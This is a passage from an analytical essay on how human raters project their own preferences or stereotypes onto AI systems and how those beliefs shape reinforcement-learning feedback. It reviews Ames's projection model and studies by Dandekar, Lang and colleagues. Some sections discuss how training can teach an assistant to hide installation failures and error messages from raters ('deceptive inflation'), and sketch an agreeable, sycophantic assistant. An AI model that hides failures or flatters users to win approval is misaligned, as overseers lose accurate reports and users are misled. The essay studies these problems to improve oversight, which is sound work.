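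Ames also applied the model to whole groups in a companion paper, *Strategies for Social Inference*. He suggested that people estimate how common an attitude is within a group by drawing on both their own attitudes and stereotypes, depending on how similar to themselves the group seems. If that is right, a rater who feels that AI systems are somewhat like her will already have projected some of her own preferences onto her picture of a typical system. Ames, Weber and Zou extended the model again in *Mind-reading in strategic interaction* (2012) to situations where people need to guess what the other side wants before choosing their own move.

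### Why the two weights tend to move in opposite directions

Students with high projection weights in Ames's data tended to have low stereotyping weights, with a correlation of −0.69. Part of this correlation may come from estimating both weights in the same regression, so the evidence that people swap one strategy for the other may be weaker than it looks.

When a rater's own scores are similar to her scores for a typical AI system, a regression can't easily separate their effects, as the earlier example with a correlation of 0.95 showed. A small accidental error in one of her scores for the assistant may then make one weight too high and the other too low, even though her strategy hasn't changed.

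If the two sets of scores correlate at c, the random errors in the two weights correlate at −c. When people see themselves as fairly typical of the target's group, c is positive, so when one weight is too high by chance, the other tends to be too low.

The weights also share a limited budget. With rescaled scores, the predictors can't explain more than all of the variation in the target's scores, which means that

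(projection weight)² + (stereotyping weight)² + 2c × (projection weight) × (stereotyping weight) ≤ 1.

If c is 0.5, a rater's stereotyping weight can be at most 0.32 when her projection weight is 0.8, and at most 0.88 when it is 0.2.

If similarity in the first study were linked only to projection, at 0.23, and had no separate link to stereotyping, we would still expect it to correlate with stereotyping at 0.23 × −0.69, or about −0.16, because the two weights correlate at −0.69. Ames found −0.18. We would therefore expect almost all of the drop in stereotyping from the rise in projection alone, so the drop adds little independent support.

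Some of the −0.69 correlation could still reflect a real trade-off. To learn more, a researcher could split the items at random and estimate the projection weight from one half and the stereotyping weight from the other, so that chance variation in one half would no longer affect both weights. If the correlation stayed strongly negative, that would be better evidence that people switch between strategies, although the budget would still account for part of it.

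### Attempts to repeat the result

Ishii and Takezawa ran four replications of Ames's work in 2017. In all four, participants projected regardless of how similar they thought the target was to themselves. This counts heavily against the model, especially since the original effects were so small, but not against projection itself.

Fujimura tried to change perceived similarity directly. In the study, 179 students read a description of a physically disabled person, and about half of them then wrote down two ways in which they resembled that person. All the students then read a story and rated eight possible reactions on a seven-point scale, first for the disabled person, then for themselves and finally for a typical physically disabled person.

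Fujimura measured each strategy by the average squared distance between two sets of ratings, so a smaller number means the student relied on that strategy more. The distance between the students' ratings for the target and for themselves was 1.18 in the group that listed similarities and 1.25 in the other group. The distance between their ratings for the target and for the typical disabled person was 2.30 in both groups. The students were projecting, and listing similarities made no noticeable difference.

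These scores avoid the problem of estimating two weights in one regression. But the report doesn't say whether the writing task made students feel more similar to the target. If the task didn't, the experiment shows only that it was ineffective.

The choice of participants may have mattered more. Fujimura had expected the students who skipped the task to stereotype, partly because students in an earlier study had done so regardless of similarity. The new participants were almost all women training to work with young children, and most had met disabled people during placements or classes. Fujimura suggests they may have had warmer attitudes towards disabled people, and cites Davis (2017), in which liking for the target also affected which strategy people used.

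Liking seriously complicates the model, because people tend to like those who resemble them. If a rater projects more onto an assistant that shares her opinions, the cause could be the similarity or her liking for the assistant. Other research has found that people project more onto members of their own group than onto outsiders. That fits Ames's model, but liking could also explain it, since people usually like their own group better.

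### What reaction times can show

In all of these studies, the evidence for people's strategies comes from their answers. Reaction times may instead show how people arrived at those answers. Ames used them in his third study, and later researchers developed a more specific test.

*Anchoring and adjustment during social inferences* (Tamir and Mitchell, 2013) starts from the idea that people judge someone else's attitude by beginning with their own and correcting it step by step. Suppose a rater scores comforting people at 6 out of 7 for herself. If she begins from that score, she should take longer to give someone else a 2 than a 5, because the 2 requires more correction. If she begins from a stereotype instead, the distance from her own score shouldn't affect how long she takes.

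In three studies, participants judged the attitudes of a similar or dissimilar person and reported their own. When the person was similar, participants took longer to give answers that were further from their own, as we would expect if they had started from their own attitudes.

Ishii, Takezawa and Tateno (2014), in *Self-projection as anchoring-and-adjustment processes*, also treated projection as a starting point that people correct, and argued that direct evidence for projection was scarce because earlier methods had problems. Wang, Simpson and Todd, in *Egocentric Anchoring-and-Adjustment Underlies Social Inferences about Known Others*, extended the idea to people the participants already knew, who varied in both similarity and familiarity. Separating similarity from familiarity is useful because people often know the preferences of similar others better, and so have less need to guess.

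*Testing the similarity-projection hypothesis using the reaction time paradigm* is the most direct check on the role of similarity, and used several kinds of task and target. In its first two studies, participants answered more slowly when the difference between self and target was larger, but only if they saw the target as similar. In the third, this also happened with dissimilar targets. The paper suggests that people may project onto a target they know little about, regardless of how similar they think it is.

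That explanation would fit AI systems well. Someone who has seen one answer from an assistant knows very little about it, and participants in the experiment by He and colleagues hadn't seen any of the chatbot's choices. If people project because they lack information, they should project onto a stranger and an unfamiliar chatbot to a similar degree, and project less as they see more of what the chatbot does.

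The reaction-time method assumes that people correct their starting point step by step, which may be wrong. If they do, rushing them should leave their answers closer to that starting point. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* tested this in four studies with 898 people, who considered a more or less random number before making an estimate. Having less time did not bring their estimates closer to that number.

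A random number is a much poorer guide than one's own attitude, so people may treat the two differently. Still, the link between distance and speed could have another cause. Someone who thinks a friend is just like her may hesitate before giving an answer that contradicts that belief. Her hesitation would look the same in the data whether or not she used her own attitude as a starting point.

### What people compare the target with

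Even if similarity matters, its effect may depend on the comparison people have in mind. In *The double-edge of similarity and difference mindsets*, Ames, Mor and Toma describe two studies in which they encouraged people to look for either similarities or differences, and varied whether people were thinking about themselves or about the target's group.

When people were thinking about themselves, looking for differences led them to stereotype more and project less, as the original model predicts. When they were thinking about the group, looking for differences made the target seem unlike the rest of the group, so they stereotyped less and projected more.

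This could easily happen with AI systems. A developer that tells raters its assistant is "not like other chatbots" encourages them to look for differences between it and other chatbots. On these results, the raters should then project more, although nobody has told them that the assistant is like them. A warning that the assistant "doesn't think like you" should instead lead them to stereotype more. Both statements stress difference, so a study that measured only how different the assistant seemed to raters could miss their opposite effects.

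It also shows that people can project onto a target without feeling especially close to it. They may do so because they have rejected the stereotype and have nothing else to use.

### People as targets and AI as a target

The two experiments by He and colleagues allow a rough comparison between human and AI targets. Most people presumably feel more similar to another person than to a chatbot, so the similarity model predicts that they will project less onto the chatbot and rely more on stereotypes about machines.

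The results on projection only partly fit this view. People projected less onto the AI than onto human targets in most of the dictator games and in the prisoner's dilemma (a slope of 0.149, compared with 0.223), but not in the two gambles. The gap is largest in problems about how to treat other people, whereas a general sense that the AI is less similar should reduce projection in every problem. People may think that a machine could share their attitude to a bet but not their generosity. The studies cannot test the prediction about stereotyping because they did not measure what participants think AI systems are like.

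In a closer test of this view, He and colleagues asked participants at the end of the AI experiment whether they agreed that AI decisions are on average similar to human decisions. They then compared the self-projection slopes of those who agreed with the slopes of everyone else.

| Problem | Slope for those who agreed | Slope for everyone else | Difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| risk100 | 0.449 | 0.327 | 0.122 (0.114) |
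| risk200 | 0.354 | 0.487 | −0.133 (0.112) |
| discounting | 0.539 | 0.416 | 0.123 (0.113) |
| dictator100 | 0.184 | 0.433 | −0.249 (0.148) |
| dictator300: tokens given away out of 300 | 0.489 | 0.416 | 0.073 (0.145) |
| dictator100x2 | 0.481 | 0.499 | −0.018 (0.131) |
| dictator100x0.5: the stranger gets half of what is given | 0.439 | 0.351 | 0.088 (0.121) |
| prisoner | 0.231 | 0.106 | 0.125 (0.059) |
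| beauty | 0.331 | 0.447 | −0.116 (0.110) |

Those who agreed projected more in five problems and less in four. The direction of the difference reverses even between dictator100 and dictator300, which differ only in the size of the pot. The difference in the prisoner's dilemma would rarely arise by chance in a single test, but the chance of at least one result this unlikely in nine tests is about one in four, if the tests are independent.

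When He and colleagues combined all nine problems, the slope was 0.033 higher among people who agreed that AI decides as humans do, with a standard error of 0.045. They found no clear sign that these people project more.

### Why this doesn't refute the model

The survey question compares AI with humans in general, while Ames's model concerns similarity to oneself. A woman who gives away far more money than most people do might think that AI makes decisions much like humans, and so expect it to be less generous than she is. Agreeing with the statement could therefore increase anthropomorphic projection without affecting self-projection, which is all that He and colleagues' slope measures.

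The estimate is also too imprecise to rule out an effect like the one Ames reported, because its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.12. If people's slopes correlate with perceived similarity at 0.23, as in Ames's first study, and we assume the slopes have a standard deviation of 0.3, then people in the upper half for perceived similarity would have slopes about 0.11 higher than people in the lower half. That difference is just inside the interval.

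People who agreed with the statement may differ from the rest in other ways that reduce projection. Participants also responded to the statement after making ten predictions about the AI, so their predictions may have shaped their opinion. Finally, Ames's model is about how people interpret ambiguous behaviour, but participants had read what the chatbot was told to do and had not watched it do anything.

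In the same data, participants who took longer than the median time to make a prediction about the AI had slopes 0.055 lower than faster participants, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. We would expect this if people start from their own choice and correct it step by step, since those who take longer should end up further from it. In the experiment with human targets, slower participants projected no less (the difference was 0.006). From Tamir and Mitchell's findings, we would expect the link for the more similar target, presumably the human. However, this evidence is weak, because the two results are not clearly different from each other and slow participants may simply be more careful people.

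### Feeling similar and being similar

Whether projection leads to a correct guess depends on how similar the rater and the assistant really are, but the rater can only go by how similar they seem, which may be misleading. If Ames's model is right, there are four possible situations.

| | The assistant's preferences are like the rater's | The assistant's preferences are unlike the rater's |
|---|---|---|
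| **The assistant seems similar** | She projects and is usually right. | She projects and is usually wrong, probably with some confidence. |
| **The assistant seems different** | She relies on her image of machines and misses a good clue, namely her own preferences. | She relies on her image of machines, and is right only if that image fits this assistant. |

Real cases fall between these extremes. Suppose a researcher rescales the rater's scores and the assistant's actual preferences to have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one, and that they correlate at c across many aims. If the rater uses nothing but her own scores, and gives them a weight of w, her average squared error is

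1 − 2wc + w².

If she ignored her own scores and guessed the average every time, the error would be 1. Projection therefore helps only if c is greater than w/2. With a weight of 0.4, it improves her guesses only if the real correlation is above 0.2. The best weight is c itself, so she can project too much even onto a target that really is similar to her.

A misleading sense of similarity can make guesses less accurate. Suppose c is 0.2 for every rater. Raters who find the assistant unfamiliar give their own scores a weight of 0.3, and their average squared error is 0.97. Others have had a pleasant chat with it about films and raise the weight to 0.5, although the chat gave them no information about the aims they are judging. Their average squared error is 1.05, which is worse than if they had guessed the average.

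Chatbots could create this problem on a large scale. People usually agree with a stranger about some things and not others, but an assistant that agrees with whatever its user says will seem similar to users who have nothing in common with each other. For example, it might praise one user for giving away most of her money and another for saving all of his, leaving both feeling that it shares their outlook. If asked how it would divide 100 tokens with a stranger, she might predict that it would give 60 and he might predict 10, although it would give the same amount in both cases.

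The assistant in this example tends to agree with people, which both users could have noticed. They missed it because each saw only one conversation. A rater who reads the two side by side would be much better able to notice it, and comparing conversations may be a more practical remedy than telling people not to project.

The opposite mistake is also possible. An assistant with a stiff, mechanical style might have preferences much like those of the person reading its answers. Because of the style, she would be more likely to think of it as a machine and disregard her own preferences, which would have been a good guide to the assistant's.

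There is a hint of this in He and colleagues' data. Participants who agreed that AI decides as humans do made errors about 8% smaller when predicting GPT-4o's choices. This is surprising, since GPT-4o's averages were far from people's in most problems. Perhaps some who disagreed relied on an image of machines that was even less accurate. The researchers did not ask about such images, so this is only a guess.

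### An experiment with an AI target

The experiments described so far varied how human an AI seemed, or whether it seemed to be a tool or a companion. A test of Ames's model would have to vary how similar the AI seems to each participant and measure what participants think the AI wants. Measuring whether they trust or like a similar chatbot more would not be enough, because a man may trust an assistant for sharing his politics and still have no idea whether it would rather comfort users or correct them.

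A study could vary how similar an assistant seems to participants by using a real assistant's answers to about 40 harmless questions of taste, such as whether it prefers the mountains or the sea. Participants would answer the same questions, then be randomly assigned to see ten of the assistant's answers that mostly match their own or ten that mostly differ. The researchers would first have to check that the assistant's answers stay the same when they reword the questions, or there would be no preference to match.

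Everyone then reads an ambiguous response from the same assistant, like the therapist answer, and rates how much the assistant cares about each of 30 aims. They also rate how much each aim matters to themselves, to a typical AI system and to a typical person. The ratings for a typical person help separate self-projection from anthropomorphic projection. Half the participants should rate themselves at the beginning and half at the end, in case thinking about their own aims makes them project more.

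The researchers should also ask participants how similar the assistant seems to them and how much they like it. To separate the effects of similarity and liking, they could make the assistant friendly to some participants and curt to others, regardless of whether its tastes match theirs. If people project more onto a friendly assistant but not onto one that shares their tastes, liking is the better explanation.

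If Ames is right, participants who see matching answers will give more weight to their own aims and less to their image of AI systems. If Ishii and Takezawa's results carry over to AI, participants will project about equally in both groups. Matching answers might also increase projection without reducing stereotyping, which would mean that one doesn't replace the other. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers should estimate the two weights from separate halves of the 30 aims.

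The study would need about 300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in projection, assuming the correlation of 0.23 reflects a causal effect and the matching answers raise perceived similarity by a full standard deviation. A weaker manipulation would need many more people, so the researchers should run a small pilot to check that the ten answers make a real difference to how similar the assistant seems.

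Half of each group could read that the same answers came from a person. This would show whether similarity works differently for machines. People may believe that a chatbot likes the sea as much as they do without concluding that it has anything else in common with them.

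## How a rater's beliefs about the AI change the feedback

A rater's guess about an assistant affects its training only if the guess changes her label. She could read the therapist answer as self-protection and still mark it as better. To work out when a belief changes a label, we need to know how raters choose.

### Three accounts of what a label means

Suppose a rater compares two segments, which are short stretches of behaviour such as two clips of a car driving. Each segment has a score S, and the chance that she prefers the first is

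exp(α × S₁) ÷ [exp(α × S₁) + exp(α × S₂)].

The number α measures how consistent she is. If α is zero, she picks at random, and if it is very large, she always picks the segment with the higher score. The three accounts differ only in what the score contains.

On the standard account, the score adds up the rewards in the segment itself:

S = Σ γᵗ × rₜ

Here t is the step number, starting from zero, rₜ is how much the rater values what happened at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later steps count for less. The label then depends only on what the rater was shown. Dandekar and colleagues give the example of a car that takes a short cut along the edge of a cliff. If the clip ends while the car is still on the road, the clip gets a high score, even though the car may be about to go over the edge.

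A second account, which they take from Knox and colleagues, scores the quality of each decision:

S = Σ γᵗ × A*(sₜ, aₜ)

In this formula, sₜ is the situation at step t and aₜ is the action taken. A*, the advantage, is the total future reward expected from taking that action and then behaving perfectly, minus the total expected from behaving perfectly from the start. The best action has an advantage of zero, and every other action has a negative advantage. People call this the regret-based model because it measures how much expected reward is lost by taking each action instead of the best one.

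It assumes that the rater imagines perfect behaviour after the clip ends. Dandekar and colleagues replace this with whatever behaviour she actually expects:

S = Σ γᵗ × Aᵇ(sₜ, aₜ)

The b stands for the policy she believes the system will follow, meaning the probability of each action in each situation. Everything else stays the same. If she expects perfect behaviour, this belief-based model gives the same answer as the regret-based one.

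### A risky path and a safe one

Dandekar and colleagues use a simple example to show how the accounts differ. A system can take a safe path or a risky one, and the risky path leads to a second choice where the system either wins or loses. Winning is worth 1, losing −1 and the safe path 0. The rater sees only the first step of each path.

On the standard account, the rater has no preference, because neither first step earns any reward. On the regret-based account, she prefers the risky path, because a perfect system would go on to win. With α at 5, she would choose it 99% of the time.

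On the belief-based account, the rater's choice depends on p, her estimate of the system's chance of winning. The risky path has an expected value of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so she prefers it when p is above one half.

Now suppose the rater knows that she would win nine times out of ten if she took the risky path herself, while her image of AI systems suggests that they win three times out of ten. She mixes the two, giving a weight of w to herself:

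p = 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.6w

This is above one half when w is more than one third. The slopes He et al. found for token amounts were all above one third, some only slightly, but a weight measured on gifts and bets may not apply to other tasks.

If the system wins 40% of the time, the risky path is worth −0.2 and the safe path is better. A rater with a weight of 0.5 on herself expects the system to win 60% of the time, so she wrongly chooses the risky path. A rater who relies entirely on her image of machines correctly chooses the safe path, although her estimate of 30% is also off. If the system won 60% of the time, the second rater's label would be wrong instead.

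All these raters want the system to win, but a developer who saw them disagree might conclude that some people like risk and others don't. Combining their labels wouldn't necessarily help. Three raters with weights of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 would estimate the chance of winning at 42%, 54% and 66%, and the majority would choose the risky path.

### How much a wrong belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues also prove a limit on the damage. Let J be the average discounted reward that the trained system earns, and let δ be the size of the rater's error about the value of one action in one situation. Then

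J(with her belief) ≥ J(with the ideal belief) − δ ÷ (1 − γ).

The proof makes strong assumptions. Raters compare single steps and never choose at random. The system stores a separate choice for each situation, so a label about one situation doesn't affect any other. Training produces a system whose choices match every label.

Under these assumptions, a wrong belief matters only if it changes which action ranks highest. When it does, the system loses at most δ each time it reaches that situation. In the worst case, it reaches that situation at every step, and the discounted losses add up to at most δ ÷ (1 − γ). With γ at 0.9, an error of 0.2 could lead to a total loss of at most 2.

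This limit is usually much higher than the actual loss. At the fork, the rater who put the chance of winning at 60% instead of 40% valued the risky path at 0.2 instead of −0.2, so δ is 0.4 if we count the payoff as part of the choice. With γ at 0.9, the formula allows a loss of 4, but her mistake loses only 0.2, and no mistake at this fork can lose more than 1. A second version of the result weights each error by how often the system reaches the situation. Since the system reaches the fork only once, at the start, that version lowers the limit to 0.4. It also suggests that developers should look first for misconceptions about things an assistant does in every conversation, since these can do far more harm than misconceptions about rare requests.

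The loss can exceed the formula's cap because of how the paper defines an ideal belief. It counts any belief as ideal if the resulting labels produce the best system that labels on those pairs could produce, and it measures δ from the nearest such belief. Suppose the trained system would always win at the fork. Beliefs of 51% and 100% both lead to the right label, so both are ideal. A rater who believes 49% is then only 0.04 away in expected payoff, and with γ at 0.9 the formula caps her loss at 0.4. But she chooses the safe path and loses a full point.

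The limit does hold if we measure δ against what the trained system would really earn, as the last step of the proof requires. Dandekar and colleagues also describe the ideal belief as accurate, which fits this reading better. But their simulation shows that an inaccurate belief can also lead to good labels.

### Wrong beliefs in a simulation

In the simulation, which has no human raters, a program moves around a seven-by-seven grid. It earns 200 points for reaching the goal and loses 200 for stepping onto either of two cliff squares. The cliffs lie on the straight line between start and goal, so a short route passes close to them.

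The researchers made the program clumsy by having it move at random some of the time. An artificial rater then labelled pairs of routes, based on an assumption about the program's clumsiness that could be right or wrong. The table gives the average discounted return after training.

| Random moves the rater assumes | None in reality | 10% in reality | 30% in reality | 50% in reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
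| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

When half the program's moves were random, it earned a return of −7.36 if trained on labels from a rater who knew this, and −8.45 if the rater assumed it had perfect control. The second rater's labels taught it to walk near the cliffs, and it often fell off. Labels from a rater with the correct belief also led to the best return when 30% of the moves were random and when none were.

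When 10% of the moves were random, however, the correct belief led to a return of 1.47, while the mistaken belief that the program never moved at random led to 3.11. When half the moves were random, raters who assumed 10% did worse than raters who assumed none, even though their assumption was closer to the truth.

Assuming perfect control in a program that moved at random half the time lost about 1.1 points, while the opposite mistake lost about 4.5. If a rater considered all four levels equally likely, assuming perfect control would give the best average, at −0.4 compared with −2.1 or worse for the other three beliefs. In this small world, the assumption that Dandekar and colleagues criticise is therefore the best default for a rater who doesn't know how limited the system is. Their case is stronger for raters who could find out.

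### Wrong beliefs in people

To test whether such beliefs affect people's labels, the researchers recruited 259 people to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car. They randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws and overtaking smoothly, the second watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched neither.

Participants then compared 15 pairs of clips. Every clip showed legal driving, but in each pair the car drove faster in one clip and more cautiously in the other. In one pair, for example, it successfully overtook a slow vehicle in one clip and stayed behind it in the other. Participants had read that their choices would help improve the car, so they had a reason to think about how it might drive in future.

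Participants who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the smooth drive (p = 0.015). The effect size (Cliff's delta) was 0.31, which Dandekar and colleagues class as small. If we ignore ties and pick one person at random from each group, the person from the crash group would prefer more cautious driving about 66% of the time.

Neither group differed clearly from the people who saw no video (p = 0.229 for the crash video and 0.847 for the smooth one). The experiment therefore can't show whether the crash made people more cautious, the smooth drive made them bolder, or both.

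The analysis also left out a lot of data. Two attention checks asked participants to compare normal driving with a crash or a car running a red light. The researchers kept only the 146 people who strongly preferred the normal driving in both checks and reported extreme confidence, then randomly removed eight to make three groups of 46. From the remaining participants, they used only the answers given with extreme confidence.

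They defend the last step by saying that unsure answers on online platforms often come from people who are rushing or have lost interest. That may be true, but confidence could also depend on which video people had watched. Two groups could make the same choices, preferring the cautious car in eight pairs and the fast one in seven. If the crash video made one group unsure whenever it preferred the fast car, analyzing only the confident answers would make that group look much more cautious. Analyzing all the answers would show whether this happened.

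The evidence that the videos changed participants' beliefs about the car is also inconclusive. After the video, participants wrote about which skills the car still needed to learn, and GPT-4 scored their comments for safety. The crash group's comments got lower scores, which suggests that the videos did change what people thought of the car. But a crash might also make people more careful about driving in general. Showing some participants a crash by a different car would separate the two explanations.

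The study is reasonable evidence that raters' beliefs about a system can change their labels, but weak evidence of how much. Nobody trained a car on the labels, so the study can't show whether the change would have made the car drive better or worse.

### From what a system can do to what it will try to do

The discussion so far concerns only the system's ability. But at the fork, the chance of winning could be low either because the system plays badly or because it is trying to do something other than win. The belief-based model treats both cases the same way because it depends only on what the rater expects the system to do next.

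The same arithmetic applies to the therapist answer. Suppose the assistant can either refer the heartbroken user to a therapist, which is worth 0, or give him practical advice and keep talking. Continuing the conversation is worth 1 if the assistant speaks up about signs that he is getting worse, and −1 if it ignores them to keep him chatting. The rater would speak up nine times out of ten, but she sees chatbots as products designed to hold people's attention and thinks a typical one would speak up three times out of ten. If she gives her own inclination a weight below one third when predicting what the assistant would do, she will mark the referral as better, even though she would rather the user got practical advice from someone she trusted.

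This step from ability to goals is an inference that the driving study did not test. Its videos showed a car driving well or badly and gave people no reason to think the car had different aims.

One reason to expect beliefs about goals to affect feedback differently is that training is supposed to change a system's goals. A car with a wide turning circle will still have it after training, but an assistant that tries to keep people talking may stop doing so, especially if raters also mark down the later messages in which it ignores warning signs. The belief that matters for a label is about the system as it will be after training, so a rater who understands today's assistant perfectly could still choose wrongly.

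Suspicion of someone's motives is harder to disprove than doubt about their ability. An hour of good driving can start to change your mind about a driver you thought was clumsy. But a rater who thinks an assistant only wants to look caring can explain away any number of caring answers, unless they come in situations where caring and wanting to look caring would lead to different behaviour.

Researchers could test the inference by giving two groups the same driving record and the same clips. One group would read that the developers designed the car to arrive as early as the law allows, and the other that they designed it to give pedestrians as much room as possible. If the groups label the clips differently, beliefs about goals affect feedback even when beliefs about skill are the same. To avoid deceiving participants, the researchers would need two real versions of the car that match the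 descriptions.

### When the rater sees only part of what happened

Raters can also be wrong about what a system has already done. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who see only part of a system's behaviour and fill in the rest. They assume that the rater judges an observation o by its average value over everything that might have happened:

score of o = Σ B(h | o) × G(h)

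In this formula, h is a full history of events, G(h) is how much the rater would value h if she saw all of it, and B(h | o) is the probability she assigns to h after seeing o. Standard training leaves out B and treats the score as the value of what actually happened, so the system learns to do whatever looks best to the rater.

Lang and colleagues' main example is an assistant that installs software and can hide its error messages. A successful installation is worth 10 more than not trying, and a failed one is worth 5 less, with a further penalty of r if the assistant hides the failure. If the installation doesn't appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried. We write q for the probability she assigns to a hidden failure.

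A reported failure scores −5 and a silent log scores −q(5 + r), so the assistant scores better by hiding a failure whenever q is below 5 ÷ (5 + r). If r is 5, the rater's feedback will teach the assistant to hide failures unless she believes that at least half of silent logs conceal one.

Too much suspicion also causes problems. Suppose the installation has only a 10% chance of success, so the assistant should leave it alone. With r at 1 and q at 0.9, doing nothing produces a silent log that scores −5.4, while an open attempt scores −3.5 on average. The assistant therefore learns to make an attempt that will probably fail, to show the rater that it isn't hiding anything. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the first problem deceptive inflation. They prove that if what the rater sees depends only on what happened, and training a system to look good to the rater produces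 one that isn't optimal, that system must show at least one of the two problems.

A rater's image of AI could affect how suspicious she is. In an appendix, Lang and colleagues describe how a perfectly rational rater would form her belief, partly from her prior idea of what policy the system follows. They don't say where that idea comes from, but an image of machines as honest calculators or as schemers would be an obvious source.

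Suppose some assistants are sneaky and the rest are open. A sneaky assistant leaves a silent log in half of its runs, always to hide a failure. An open one leaves a silent log in a tenth of its runs, always because it didn't try. A rater who initially believes that 20% of assistants are sneaky will put the chance that a silent log means a hidden failure at 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.08), or 56%. A rater who starts at 10% will put it at 36%. With r at 5, the first rater's feedback favours reporting failures and the second's favours hiding them, even though both dislike hidden failures equally.

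If the rater knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly, she would, on average, neither overrate nor underrate its behaviour. Lang and colleagues consider these conditions unrealistic. Training makes it harder for her to know how the system behaves, because the system keeps changing and her beliefs about it may stay the same.

### Recovering what the rater wanted

A developer who knows what a rater believed can interpret the rater's feedback differently. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case in which people watched a video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Some praised the hand when it was only in front of the ball, because from that angle it seemed to be holding the ball. A developer who knows they believed the hand had grasped the ball can treat their praise as evidence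 that they value grasping.

This can work even when nobody knows how the hand really behaved in a given clip, but it has limits. Lang and colleagues prove that feedback and a correct model of the rater's belief leave only two things about her values undetermined. The first is a constant added to the value of every history, which doesn't affect what the system should do. The second, which they call the ambiguity, consists of changes to her values that average to zero, under her beliefs, for each thing she could observe.

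In the software example, the assistant may have switched off error messages before an installation that then succeeds. The rater sees the same success message either way. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, her feedback reveals only their average value. She would give the same labels if success were worth 10 in both cases as she would if it were worth −100 with the messages on and 120 with them off. A learning algorithm that inferred the second pair of values would reward the assistant for switching off error messages, even though it had modelled the rater's belief correctly.

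Lang and colleagues tested the corrected method on four toy cases, using an artificial rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard training failed to find the best behaviour in any of them, while the corrected method found it in three. In one of those three, the theory had predicted that some ambiguity would remain, and the researchers attributed the success to luck. In the fourth case, the assistant still learned to hide its errors.

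Developers will never know a rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a proportionally small error in the inferred values. How small the first error must be depends on the task, so a rough guess about the rater's beliefs may not be accurate enough.

### Beliefs about features

People rarely imagine every possible history of events. Lang and Forré instead assume that a rater thinks in terms of a few features, such as whether a program works or has a security hole. Behaviour has a true value and a value as the rater sees it:

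true value = Σ (actual strength of feature i) × (value of feature i)

feedback = Σ (believed strength of feature i) × (value of feature i)

The mathematics allows a feature to be a motive, although Lang and Forré don't discuss that use. Suppose a rater values care for the user at 3 and self-protection at −4. She sees the therapist answer as pure self-protection and gives it −4, and she sees the page of practical advice as pure care and gives it 3. Standard training would teach the assistant to stop recommending therapists. A developer who knew how she had interpreted the answers could work out both of her values. If the therapist answer had come from care, the developer could then correct its score to 3.

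The correction needs both answers, because the rater's feedback on the therapist answer alone would show what she thinks of self-protection but not how she values care. In general, the method works if the combinations of features that raters believe they see are varied enough to build every combination that can really occur, even if raters are sometimes wrong about what they see. Lang and Forré give the example of someone who reviews four pieces of code and misses the only security hole. Her feedback would be the same whether she hated or loved security holes. If she also reviews a fifth piece and notices a hole in it, the developer can infer her values correctly, even though she still misses the first.

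This is hard to apply to motives, mainly because the developer has to know the actual strength of each feature. Developers can test whether code has a security hole, but they have no comparable test for whether an answer came from care. At most, they can check whether the assistant behaves as a caring one would across many conversations.

Lang and Forré show that a developer doesn't need the rater's exact features if a substitute model can represent the same values and feedback. They suggest building one from the internal workings of a capable AI model. To imitate the rater's misunderstandings, developers could prompt that model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. The paper has no experiments, and they describe this as the most speculative part of their proposal. They point out that a model told to imitate a person may change its output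 without changing how it represents the facts internally.

Imitating a typical evaluator would also miss how raters differ in the motives they project onto the same answer. It would be cheaper and probably more accurate to ask each rater what she thought the assistant was doing, at least for a sample of comparisons.

### Giving raters better information

Correcting raters' beliefs may be easier than modeling them. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the system's known limitations before they start, which helps only if the raters understand them. They also recommend collecting labels in rounds and showing raters the latest version of the system before each round. This adds little work, because the developer only has to run the system and record what it does.

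Their evidence for the second recommendation is that a single video changed people's labels. But the two videos were chosen to give opposite impressions of the car, so at least one must have been misleading. The study shows that developers can change raters' beliefs, but not whether representative examples would make those beliefs more accurate. An experiment could test that by asking raters to predict the system's behaviour before and after they see the examples.

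A few examples can mislead even when the developer picks them at random. If an assistant fails in 5% of conversations, a rater who reads 20 of them has a 36% chance of seeing no failure. She would have to read 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The developer would do better to show her several failures and tell her how common they are.

Raters who watch a system early in training, when it is clumsy, may become more cautious than the finished system requires. In the simulation, expecting a perfectly controlled program to slip half the time was one of the more harmful mistakes. Showing raters each new version reduces this problem, but labels from earlier rounds still reflect what raters believed at the time, so a developer may want to collect some of them again.

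Sometimes the developer can show raters what happens next so they don't have to guess. At the fork, raters could watch ten complete runs of the risky path and see the system win four of them. For the therapist answer, they could read how several conversations continued after each kind of reply, including one in which the user already had a therapist. They would still have to decide which outcomes they prefer, which is what the developer wanted to ask them.

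Raters may also need help to understand what they are shown. Lang and Forré cite research in which AI-written criticisms helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. For raters who can't see everything, Lang and colleagues mention combining many cheap labels based on partial information with a few expensive ones based on full information.

### When informing raters becomes manipulation

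The same videos that correct a rater's beliefs can also be used to manipulate her. Dandekar and colleagues distinguish the two by whether the examples represent how the system really behaves. A developer who hides failures so that raters will favour bolder behaviour is manipulating them, and their labels become a poor guide to what they want.

That rule needs some additions. Read literally, it forbids showing extra failures, but doing so is harmless if raters know that the developer selected the examples and how often such failures occur. The rule also allows a developer to show a representative set of answers with a note that "the assistant cares about you". The answers would be accurate, but the note would tell raters which motive to infer from them, and that inference is the uncertain part.

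A developer can also tell raters what to assume, for example that the assistant will follow up competently on whatever it starts. Lang and Forré mention work by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues on influencing raters so that their choices fit a theoretical model. Openly telling raters what to assume isn't deceptive if they understand that it is an assumption. But it changes what their labels mean, so the developer can no longer use them as evidence that people would want the behaviour from an assistant that might not follow up.

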